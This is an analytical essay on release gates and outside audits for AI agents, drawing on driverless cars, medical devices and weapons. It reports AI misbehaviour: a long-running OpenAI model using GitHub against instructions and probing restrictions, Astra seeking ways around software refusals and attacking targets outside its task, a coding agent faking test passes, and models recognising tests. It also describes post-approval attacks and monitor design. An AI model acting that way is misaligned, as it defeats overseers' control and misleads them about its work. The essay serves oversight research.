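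Each method has an owner, who proposes a target and reports the results. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets before each evaluation, and it also approves the release. The board decides where the new version may drive, how quickly it spreads through the fleet and how many miles it may cover. The mileage cap limits the harm from whatever the tests missed. If the evidence only rules out rates above one serious-injury crash per million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number of such crashes at or below 0.2.

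In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles has to approve the driving conditions Waymo chooses for its vehicles. A Waymo filing with the state's utilities regulator includes a map of the area that the department approved on 21 November 2025.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use, and Waymo (2025) says that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. No criterion has formal priority over the others. The board weighs all twelve together, although a single event has blocked a release before. This freedom lets the board notice patterns it would miss if it judged each score separately, but it also lets the board excuse a bad score when a launch is due. Hard caps on a few criteria would make the board less tempted to do so.

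*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) studied testing at several companies. Participants found it difficult to define "safe enough", and none reported a generally effective way to set acceptance criteria. One participant used structured safety arguments, which helped to organise the evidence, but the company still had to decide how much risk to accept.

### The crash record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about three crashes with a serious injury or death. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58, so Waymo's cars had 95% fewer. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat them.

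The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, separately analysed crashes from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. For injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, but their agreement makes it less likely that the result came from Waymo's choice of method.

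A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a dangerous fault in its shared software. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo issued the recall after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A software fault like this can affect every car that meets a similar closure, whereas a confused human driver is a danger on only one ramp. The crash rate would reveal the fault only after people had been hurt, so release tests need to check for it first.

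### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator that samples conditions at the rate they occur on real roads spends nearly all its runs on uneventful driving. A search algorithm can find dangerous conditions in fewer runs, in effect acting as an automated red team for the car. It varies conditions such as the rain, a pedestrian's speed and the position of a parked van, keeps the combinations that came closest to a crash, and varies those again.

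The search finds crashes quickly, but the share of its runs that end in a crash is much higher than the share on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each crash a weight. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in real use and q(x) the probability that the algorithm picks them. Let f(x) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. After N runs, the estimated probability of a crash is

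P = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If the algorithm picks certain conditions 1,000 times as often as they really occur, a crash in those conditions therefore counts as a thousandth of a crash. The algorithm must have some chance of picking each condition in which the car could crash, and the testers must know that chance.

Suppose testers simulate 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian:

| Conditions | Real share, p | Simulated share, q | Weight, p/q | Crashes | Weighted crashes |
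|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.99% | 20% | 4.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy rain | 1% | 30% | 0.033 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Heavy rain, at night, from behind a van | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 500 | 0.1 |

The car crashed in 5% of the runs, but the weighted total is 0.3, so the estimated probability of a crash per encounter is 0.3/10,000, or 3 in 100,000. The six crashes in heavy rain add twice as much to the weighted total as the 500 in the worst conditions, because heavy rain is much more common. An engineer who looked only at the number of crashes would fix the wrong problem first. Without the search, 10,000 runs would most likely have produced no crashes.

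The estimate also depends on the first row's count of zero crashes in ordinary conditions. A single crash there would have a weight of 4.95 and raise the estimate about seventeenfold. The 2,000 ordinary runs without a crash can exclude only crash rates above about 0.15%, and a rate of 0.15% would be far too high for a car. The testers therefore need many more ordinary runs, or millions of real miles, to support this part of the estimate.

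This works because developers can measure what p describes, and it does not react to the car. Rain doesn't become more common because a car handles it badly. The distribution can still change when the service expands. Waymo's current cities have no appreciable snow, so weights from Phoenix would be useless in Minneapolis, but the company can look up Minneapolis's snowfall before it sends a car there.

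The retailer has no such records for fraud, and fraudsters react to what works. Suppose a message forged to look as if it came from the warehouse fools the refund agent 10% of the time and appears in one email in 10,000. At 10,000 emails a month, it causes about one theft every ten months. If somebody then describes the trick on a forum and it starts to appear in one email in 100, the retailer loses ten $5,000 refunds a month, five times what it can bear. p has risen a hundredfold because the trick works, even though the agent and its test results haven't changed.

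For attacks, the retailer should drop the weights and assume that every attacker will use the best trick the red team found. It can keep the weights for ordinary mistakes, such as misread receipts, because honest customers don't photograph their receipts badly on purpose. Waymo makes a similar distinction. Its cybersecurity criterion starts from how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do. Staff may also consider how likely an attack is, if they have that information.

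### Medical devices and updates approved in advance

A company that improves its medical software after approval could end up applying to the regulator again for each new version. To avoid this, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray (2024), a law firm, describes the final guidance of December 2024, under which the FDA authorises a set of later changes as part of the first application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the version from August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts. For software that looks for strokes on brain scans, they might read like this:

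| Part of the plan | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain the software once a year on images from new models of scanner |
| Method for developing, validating and introducing them | Test on 2,000 new scans, and release only if the software finds at least 95% of strokes and wrongly flags at most 10% of healthy patients, for every model of scanner |
| Assessment of their impact | Retraining could make results worse on older scanners, so test those separately and keep the previous version available |

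Ballard Spahr, another law firm, explains that the manufacturer can release the retrained software without a new application if it meets these limits. If the software finds only 94% of strokes, the plan does not permit the update. The plan does not cover teaching the software to look for tumours, so the manufacturer would have to apply again for that change.

The plan commits the manufacturer to a test before anybody knows the result. The regulator judges the method once instead of every version, which saves time but makes it rely on the manufacturer to run the later tests honestly. The limits should be fixed, as the 95% is here, because comparing each version only with the last would let the software get slightly worse every year. Each test also needs new scans that the engineers have not used in retraining.

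The retailer could write a similar plan for the refund agent and have its internal auditors approve it. The plan might allow new wording in the prompt and a longer returns period, as long as the new version passes 149 fresh attacks and a set of ordinary requests. It would not cover a new tool or a higher refund limit. The plan would be stricter than sorting changes into risk tiers, because it also sets the test and the pass mark for each kind of change.

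A plan is much less useful when the model itself changes. The retailer cannot describe in advance what its provider will alter, and even the provider has difficulty, because a new general-purpose model can gain an ability that nobody had listed. Unlike a plan to retrain the stroke software on data from new scanners, a plan to train a more capable model does not describe even roughly what will change, so a new model should go through the whole gate again.

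### Weapons and senior review

Weapons testers have to account for opponents who study the system and look for ways to fool it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires tests in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work.

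Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two points. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, review the weapon before formal development. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Some systems are exempt, such as operator-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

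AI developers could usefully copy the first of the two reviews because it takes place before the department has spent most of the money, when reviewers can still change the design or refuse the project at a reasonable cost. The limits on time and area are also useful because they restrict the damage from a mistake even if nobody can estimate its probability, as the $50 limit does for the refund agent.

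However, the directive sets no numerical limit on unintended attacks, and the reviewers belong to the department that wants the weapon. Whether a weapon needs review also depends on the directive's definitions. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the meaning is unclear, a programme under pressure has a reason to describe its weapon as one that needs no review.

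The 2023 version seems to have still been in force in July 2026, when Tan called for updating its definitions rather than overhauling it. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. It is unclear whether the new post will affect the senior reviews.

### What carries over to general-purpose agents

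The methods from these fields depend on conditions that agents often do not meet:

| | Driverless taxi | Medical software | Autonomous weapon | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving in approved areas | A stated medical use | A stated kind of mission | Whatever the user asks |
| Environment | Changes slowly | Changes slowly | Enemies adapt | Attackers adapt, and websites and tools change |
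| Data on failures | Crash reports, but few companies publish mileage | Reports of serious incidents | Mostly secret | Few reports, rarely with the number of tasks |
| Who approves release | The company, within limits set by regulators | FDA | Senior defence officials | Usually the developer or the company deploying it |

The first condition is the easiest for a company to create. The refund agent has a narrow task, so the retailer can list the situations it will meet, estimate how often each occurs and compare its errors with the clerks'. Nobody can do this analysis for an agent that books travel in the morning and edits a company's software in the afternoon. A company that buys such an agent can still approve it for one job at a time, with only the tools the job requires. The developer sells it for every job at once, so they have to rely more on capability thresholds and safeguards that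 work across tasks.

When the environment is unstable, release decisions should give more weight to the worst attack the testers found and to limits that hold when the agent is fooled. Caps on exposure can be applied to AI agents almost unchanged. A developer could limit a new agent to a fixed number of tasks, as Waymo's board limits miles, and raise the number as evidence accumulates.

Better incident data would cost little compared with the tests. IIHS had crash reports from several driverless-car companies but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the others did not publish their mileage. Its researchers also had to read the reports one by one, and judged only 22% of 736 crashes serious enough that a person would have reported them to the police. Agent developers could avoid both problems by agreeing now on what counts as an incident and publishing how many tasks their agents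 perform, by task type and permission level.

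## Why a system can pass and still fail

Even when luck plays no part, an agent can pass its tests with a useless program. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case that the computer scientist Ion Stoica described at a conference. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each expected answer instead.

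Stoica and his colleagues attribute such a pass to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write in the requirements. Here, nobody had written that the database must store whatever users put into it. The model gap is the difference between the conditions testers assume and those in real use, where data rarely follows such a convenient pattern. Random test data would have exposed this fault, but not a database that loses everything when it restarts, unless somebody had also thought to require that data survive a restart.

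### A long-running model at OpenAI

Test conditions are especially likely to differ from real ones when an agent works for much longer than its tests last. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited, monitored internal use, the model did things that the pre-deployment tests had missed.

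This is the model that posted results on GitHub after being told to use only Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same public contest had already copied the method into their own entries, and a rollback could not undo that.

The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, and some of its steps looked acceptable individually but led to a result that nobody would have approved. Controls that judge one action at a time can miss this. The refund agent's $50 limit has the same weakness. If a customer complains ten times about one $490 order, the agent could pay out $49 each time without exceeding the limit, and a test that uses only single emails would not reveal the problem.

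OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into new tests. It reports that better results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in use. It had found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm.

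OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

The replay is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model doesn't always repeat what it did before. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards with these failures in mind, so the replay can't show whether they would catch a new kind of failure. The weeks of monitored use are better evidence on that point.

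Still, other companies could copy the procedure. No set of tests will match real use exactly, so companies should start with few users and limit the agent's permissions enough that any problem the tests missed does little harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, companies have to apply the same caution to the tests themselves.

### How common false passes are

In several VentureBeat surveys in 2026, roughly 42% to 52% of companies that test before deployment had shipped an agent or other language-model feature in the past 12 months that passed internal tests and later failed in production (summarised in Kota, 2026, *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*).

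The June survey, reported in VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap*, had 157 respondents from organisations with at least 100 employees, and 38% of the respondents made the final decision on buying AI. Half of all respondents reported a failure that reached customers after the feature had passed its tests, and a quarter had seen this more than once. The 50% seems to be a share of all respondents, because it adds up to 100% with the 36% who said no, the 8% who don't test and the 6% who don't track causes. VentureBeat describes it as half of the organisations that run tests, but the share among those is probably about 54%.

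The later surveys disagree more than Kota's range suggests. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the July figure was again just under half. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August it was 61% of those that test. In October it was 42%, but Kota adds that only about half of those failures reached customers, so the comparable figure would be nearer 21%. Since the question covers a whole year, the true rate can hardly have fallen from 61% to 21% in two months. The surveys more likely differed in their wording or in who answered. The respondents are VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the July and August groups were separate.

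Even a perfect survey of this kind would not show how often a pass is wrong, because it counts companies, not releases. If 5% of approved releases later failed, a company with 14 releases a year would have a 51% chance of at least one failure, so about half of such companies could report a false pass even though 95% of passes were sound. The surveys also count a wrong answer the same as a broken workflow, and they don't show how much worse the companies would have done without testing.

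Many failures probably go unnoticed too. In June, 51% of organisations monitored only whether their agents were functioning, and 23% monitored whether the answers were right. A company that never checks its agent's answers will report few failures. Daniel Morris of Sinch, a communications company that ran its own survey, argues in *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* that the most advanced organisations see their failures sooner but don't have fewer of them.

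The surveys are therefore decent evidence that false passes are common among companies that use agents, but not a reliable measure of the rate. A company can get a more useful figure from its own records by counting how many releases its gate approved and how many of those it later had to repair or withdraw.

### Models that recognise a test

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, looked for signs of this recognition in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Apollo found them in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. For the older GPT-5.5, the figure at the high setting was 27.7%.

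This is one reason Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence. Apollo had already faced the same difficulty with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much "without substantial further experiments".

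The effect can be large. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and testers see no misbehaviour in 500 runs. Only the runs in which it did not recognise the test say anything about real use:

| Share of tests recognised | Runs that count | Rates of misbehaviour excluded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | Above 0.6% |
| 50% | 250 | Above 1.2% |
| 95% | 25 | Above 11% |
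| All | 0 | None |

Testers can count only the tests that the model writes about recognising, so they can't be sure it didn't recognise others. If it recognised no others, the damage would be modest. OpenAI uses the term metagaming for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario. OpenAI says on its research page that metagaming is harmless in itself but is a prerequisite for getting around monitoring, and that it may not remain visible in a model's written reasoning. Astra's reasoning already reveals less than its predecessor's.

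Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model may act carelessly because it thinks nothing around it is real, which might explain some of what the UK AI Security Institute saw when Astra attacked targets outside its task. Those tests at least show that a model doesn't always behave well when it suspects it is in a simulation.

OpenAI has some evidence that test awareness doesn't explain Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. In its simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received 53% fewer serious flags. If Astra had behaved better only when it noticed the test, that gap should have shrunk when OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model showed awareness. On those tasks, Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags.

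The simulation was also fairly realistic. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of runs, one real and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Metagaming was almost equally common in real use and in the simulation, which OpenAI takes as a further sign that the method works.

This evidence is reassuring about tests built from real work, but the comparison can't account for awareness that Astra never wrote down. Astra may also be better at spotting a simulation than the older model that acted as judge. OpenAI found significantly more metagaming in the artificial test where Astra never took the planted answers. Much of Astra's reasoning there seemed to be about whether the task was deliberately impossible, so it doesn't prove that the model had spotted the trap. Even so, a perfect score on such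 a test deserves less weight than a moderate improvement on ordinary tasks.

Testers can reduce the problem by using real work wherever possible and reporting test awareness alongside misbehaviour. OpenAI says that results with a lot of visible metagaming can be treated like results from tests the model was trained on. This would be a good rule for a release gate, because it would stop a team from counting those results as clean passes. Using real work is easier for the retailer, because the refund agent reads real emails as they arrive in the shadow stage, and little besides the dummy payment tool could reveal that it isn't live.

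### Behaviour that changes after approval

Even a realistic test that the agent doesn't recognise as a test covers only the period before approval. Suppose the refund agent checks returns on a parcel-tracking page that a dishonest company controls. The company reports every parcel accurately during the tests, but after the launch it starts confirming returns that never arrived. An honest company would have produced the same test results, so no number of test cases could have revealed the dishonesty.

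Singh proved in October 2026 that this limit applies to any test if the attacker can see when approval happens and keeps its access afterwards, and if nobody can withdraw the approval or inspect what follows. The model itself doesn't have to be deceptive. Singh compares the problem to defeat devices, which make cars comply with the rules during a test but not on the road.

The expected number of extra failures that such an attacker can cause is at least

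H × (v − p) × (1 − γ),

where H is the number of tasks after approval, v the failure rate during the attack, p the failure rate without it, and 1 − γ the minimum chance that the gate approves a system nobody is attacking. If the gate approves 95% of such agents, and the tracking company can raise the share of wrong refunds from 1% to 21%, it can cause 190 extra wrong refunds in the next 1,000. The number of tests doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test lowers the figure only if it also blocks more good agents.

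Singh confirmed the effect in experiments. When an attack on a banking agent began only after approval, it caused about two extra security violations for every four tasks. Hiding the moment of approval may not help much, because a language model playing the attacker inferred that moment from unreliable hints and concentrated its interventions after it.

Monitoring the system after approval and making that approval revocable does help. In Singh's trials, live monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its running score. The agent also completed fewer tasks, because it stopped working once the monitor revoked its approval. Singh proved that, with a suitable monitor, failures above the expected rate grow roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. A hundred times as many tasks would then allow about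 ten times as many extra failures.

The retailer could apply this by regularly comparing a sample of refunds with the warehouse's own records and having the software suspend the agent if too many don't match. The monitoring must not rely on the tracking page, because the attacker would then control the evidence too. A cap on total refunds per day would limit the loss before the software suspends the agent.

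### Pressure on the gate

The people who run a release gate are usually under pressure to get a product through it, and the easiest concession is to shorten the tests. Apollo tested Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on only two of them. It completed at least 30,000 runs, so it had plenty of data, but it probably lacked the time to design further experiments that could show whether Astra behaved well because it recognised the test.

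Calendar time matters even more for long-running agents. OpenAI says such models may work for hours, days or weeks, and adding computers can't shorten a two-week run to three days. A company should set a minimum testing period in advance, count it from the day testers receive the final version, and make it longer than the longest task the agent will do. If the testers run out of time, the company should list what they didn't finish in its release decision.

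Tests can also leak into training. Engineers use known failures to improve a model, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. This is a good way to repair a model, but a good test score means less the more closely the training resembles the test. Some leaks are accidental, as when Astra recalled a published software flaw during a test of its hacking ability.

One remedy is to write new tests after training has ended. OpenAI did this for two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. In one, an automatic reviewer refused an action, and Astra never tried to bypass the refusal. In the other, the refusal or warning came from the surrounding software, and Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs at maximum effort, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were mostly low-stakes situations without the product's other safeguards, but a customer who saw only the first result might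 have relied on it and missed this behavior. New tests also go out of date, because later models' training data may include descriptions of them.

Companies under pressure may also remove the person who approves releases. According to VentureBeat, companies that had had a false pass by July were the most likely to be removing that person. This might be because companies with many agents have more chances of a false pass and more to gain from automatic approval.

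The trend seems to have changed in August. Among respondents whose companies deploy autonomous agents, 56% allowed some changes to go live on automated tests alone or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb found a similar fall among final decision-makers, so a different mix of respondents doesn't fully explain the change. The survey didn't establish why companies had become more cautious.

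Developers face pressure to change a threshold when it is about to stop a release. Anthropic replaced its policy two weeks after reporting that it was becoming hard to show that its models were below one threshold, and OpenAI announced a revision of its framework while it was applying the old one to Astra. Neither change proves bad faith, because a developer learns most about a threshold when a model gets close to it. If the retailer discovers that a typical fraud costs $500 rather than $5,000, it has a good reason to raise its allowed attack success rate from 2% to 20%. But if it discovers this the day after the agent fails at 2%, nobody can easily tell whether it raised the limit to correct a mistake or to get the agent released.

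The retailer can avoid most of this suspicion by judging the current version against the old threshold and applying the new one only from the next version. If it can't wait, it should treat the release as a waiver. It should also publish both thresholds with the test result, so customers can see whether the agent improved or the retailer lowered the threshold.

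## Who audits the gate and what the law requires

A minimum testing period or a rule against late changes to a threshold restrains a company only if somebody outside the launch team checks that the company followed it. The retailer can ask its internal auditors or hire an outside firm. For the most capable models, a few small organisations invited by the developers do most of the checking, and governments are only beginning to acquire their own powers to check.

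### What an auditor can check

An auditor can ask whether the company followed its procedure, whether the tests support the claim, and whether the threshold was right. A good answer to one question is weak evidence of a good answer to the others. For example, the retailer might have run all 149 attacks on the exact version it released, and drawn them from a fair sample of known fraud, but set its 2% limit without counting stolen addresses.

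| Question | What the auditor needs | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its procedure? | Dated records and private talks with staff | Is the approved version the one customers use? |
| Do the tests support the claim? | The system itself, without filters or usage limits, and the complete logs | Do fresh attacks fail too? |
| Was the threshold right? | Internal data on losses, incidents and use | What does a stolen address cost, and whom? |

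Checking the procedure takes the least work of these. The auditor compares the hashes in the approval record with those of the live software, checks that the criteria were set before the results came in, and rescores some of the logs. If the judge scored 10% of the attacks wrongly, a random sample of 30 would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one mistake. Talking to staff also helps because they may remember things the records leave out, such as an alert that somebody dismissed without writing down why.

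An auditor usually has to run its own tests to check whether existing tests support a claim. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Updates* page also describes a three-week exercise in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses that they could hardly have found by reading a description of the system.

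An auditor can show what a threshold permits and which losses it leaves out. Even with full access, they cannot determine whether the threshold was right, because that depends partly on whose losses should count.

Reviewers can learn a lot about weak evidence from documents alone. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also shared an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring its own research speed, and the questions from a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

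METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests of the model, supported it. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. The owner of a gate should take that kind of finding seriously even though the decision stands, because a company that reaches the right answer with a bad survey may use the same survey next time, when the answer is different.

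### METR's November 2026 work on Anthropic

METR next examined the risk of AI speeding up AI research, for which Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they saw when each unreleased model became available to most employees. Outsiders normally can't see that date, although it marks when a model can start helping to build its successor. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself and hadn't asked to.

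Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimates varied a good deal:

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
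| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but with substantial uncertainty. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

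A threshold of 2 falls within most of these ranges. Under AgentAssay's rule for agents, the verdict would be "inconclusive", and a person would have to decide what to do.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more definite than the private version, which METR could read. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. It described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

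METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed their early warning threshold. Within a week, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

The public sentence in the August report was misleading, though not clearly false, because it left out what a reader would most want to know: how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. A reviewer who had seen only the public version could not have discovered the omission.

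### What Anthropic redacted

The public can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

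Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a better reason than most, because if the evidence shows which uses of AI make research faster, publishing it could worsen the risk that METR was measuring. But withholding it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

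A second reviewer could help. If a government institute also read the full evidence and confirmed that it supported METR's conclusions, the public would depend on two organisations' judgement instead of one, and Anthropic would not have to reveal the evidence to its competitors.

### Who chooses Anthropic's reviewers

Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report. Anthropic selects the reviewers, but the Trust has to approve them. The company must also brief the Trust regularly, which matters because the Trust can't request a review of a problem it hasn't heard about. This arrangement is better than letting the executives who want a release choose their own reviewers, but the policy gives nobody outside Anthropic's governance the power to order a review.

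Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It wants evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI announced a similar programme on 16 November. In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside the company for weeks or months and see material that it doesn't publish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of most of the agreements, and two of the assessors have published their own terms:

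| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, to find and fix faults | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including what its monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of monitoring |
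| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of the scoring | Six weeks from early December, one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes deep but narrow access: on-site work with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

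Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls short of that promise. He seems to be right, since Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go directly to the committee, which has authority over OpenAI's management and will receive Transluce's complete findings. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and Transluce can't appeal to anyone beyond it.

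OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* addresses conflicts of interest with protocols for disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are legitimate, but the approval requirement still gives OpenAI a say in who assesses it.

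Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its work shouldn't count as an audit.

The publication rules are the most important terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential.

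Transluce controls its report but is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research model. Any alarming finding about such a model will reach the committee but not the public.

### Payment, access and time

Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because Anthropic can end its access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also points out that METR had about 35 employees, most of whom probably don't evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

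METR takes no cash from the developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, which got the money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

Gyges goes too far in calling the bank comparison a malicious lie, and it is hard to see how anyone would use such a long chain of funding to influence a particular review. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't obviously depend on any one grant. It has also published criticism of Anthropic. The point about revocable access is much stronger, because a reviewer who wants to return next year has a reason to soften criticism even if nobody asks. The published reviews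 can't show whether this has happened.

METR used to describe its role more modestly. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its access has grown since then, but it still can't compel a developer to show it anything or to act on what it finds.

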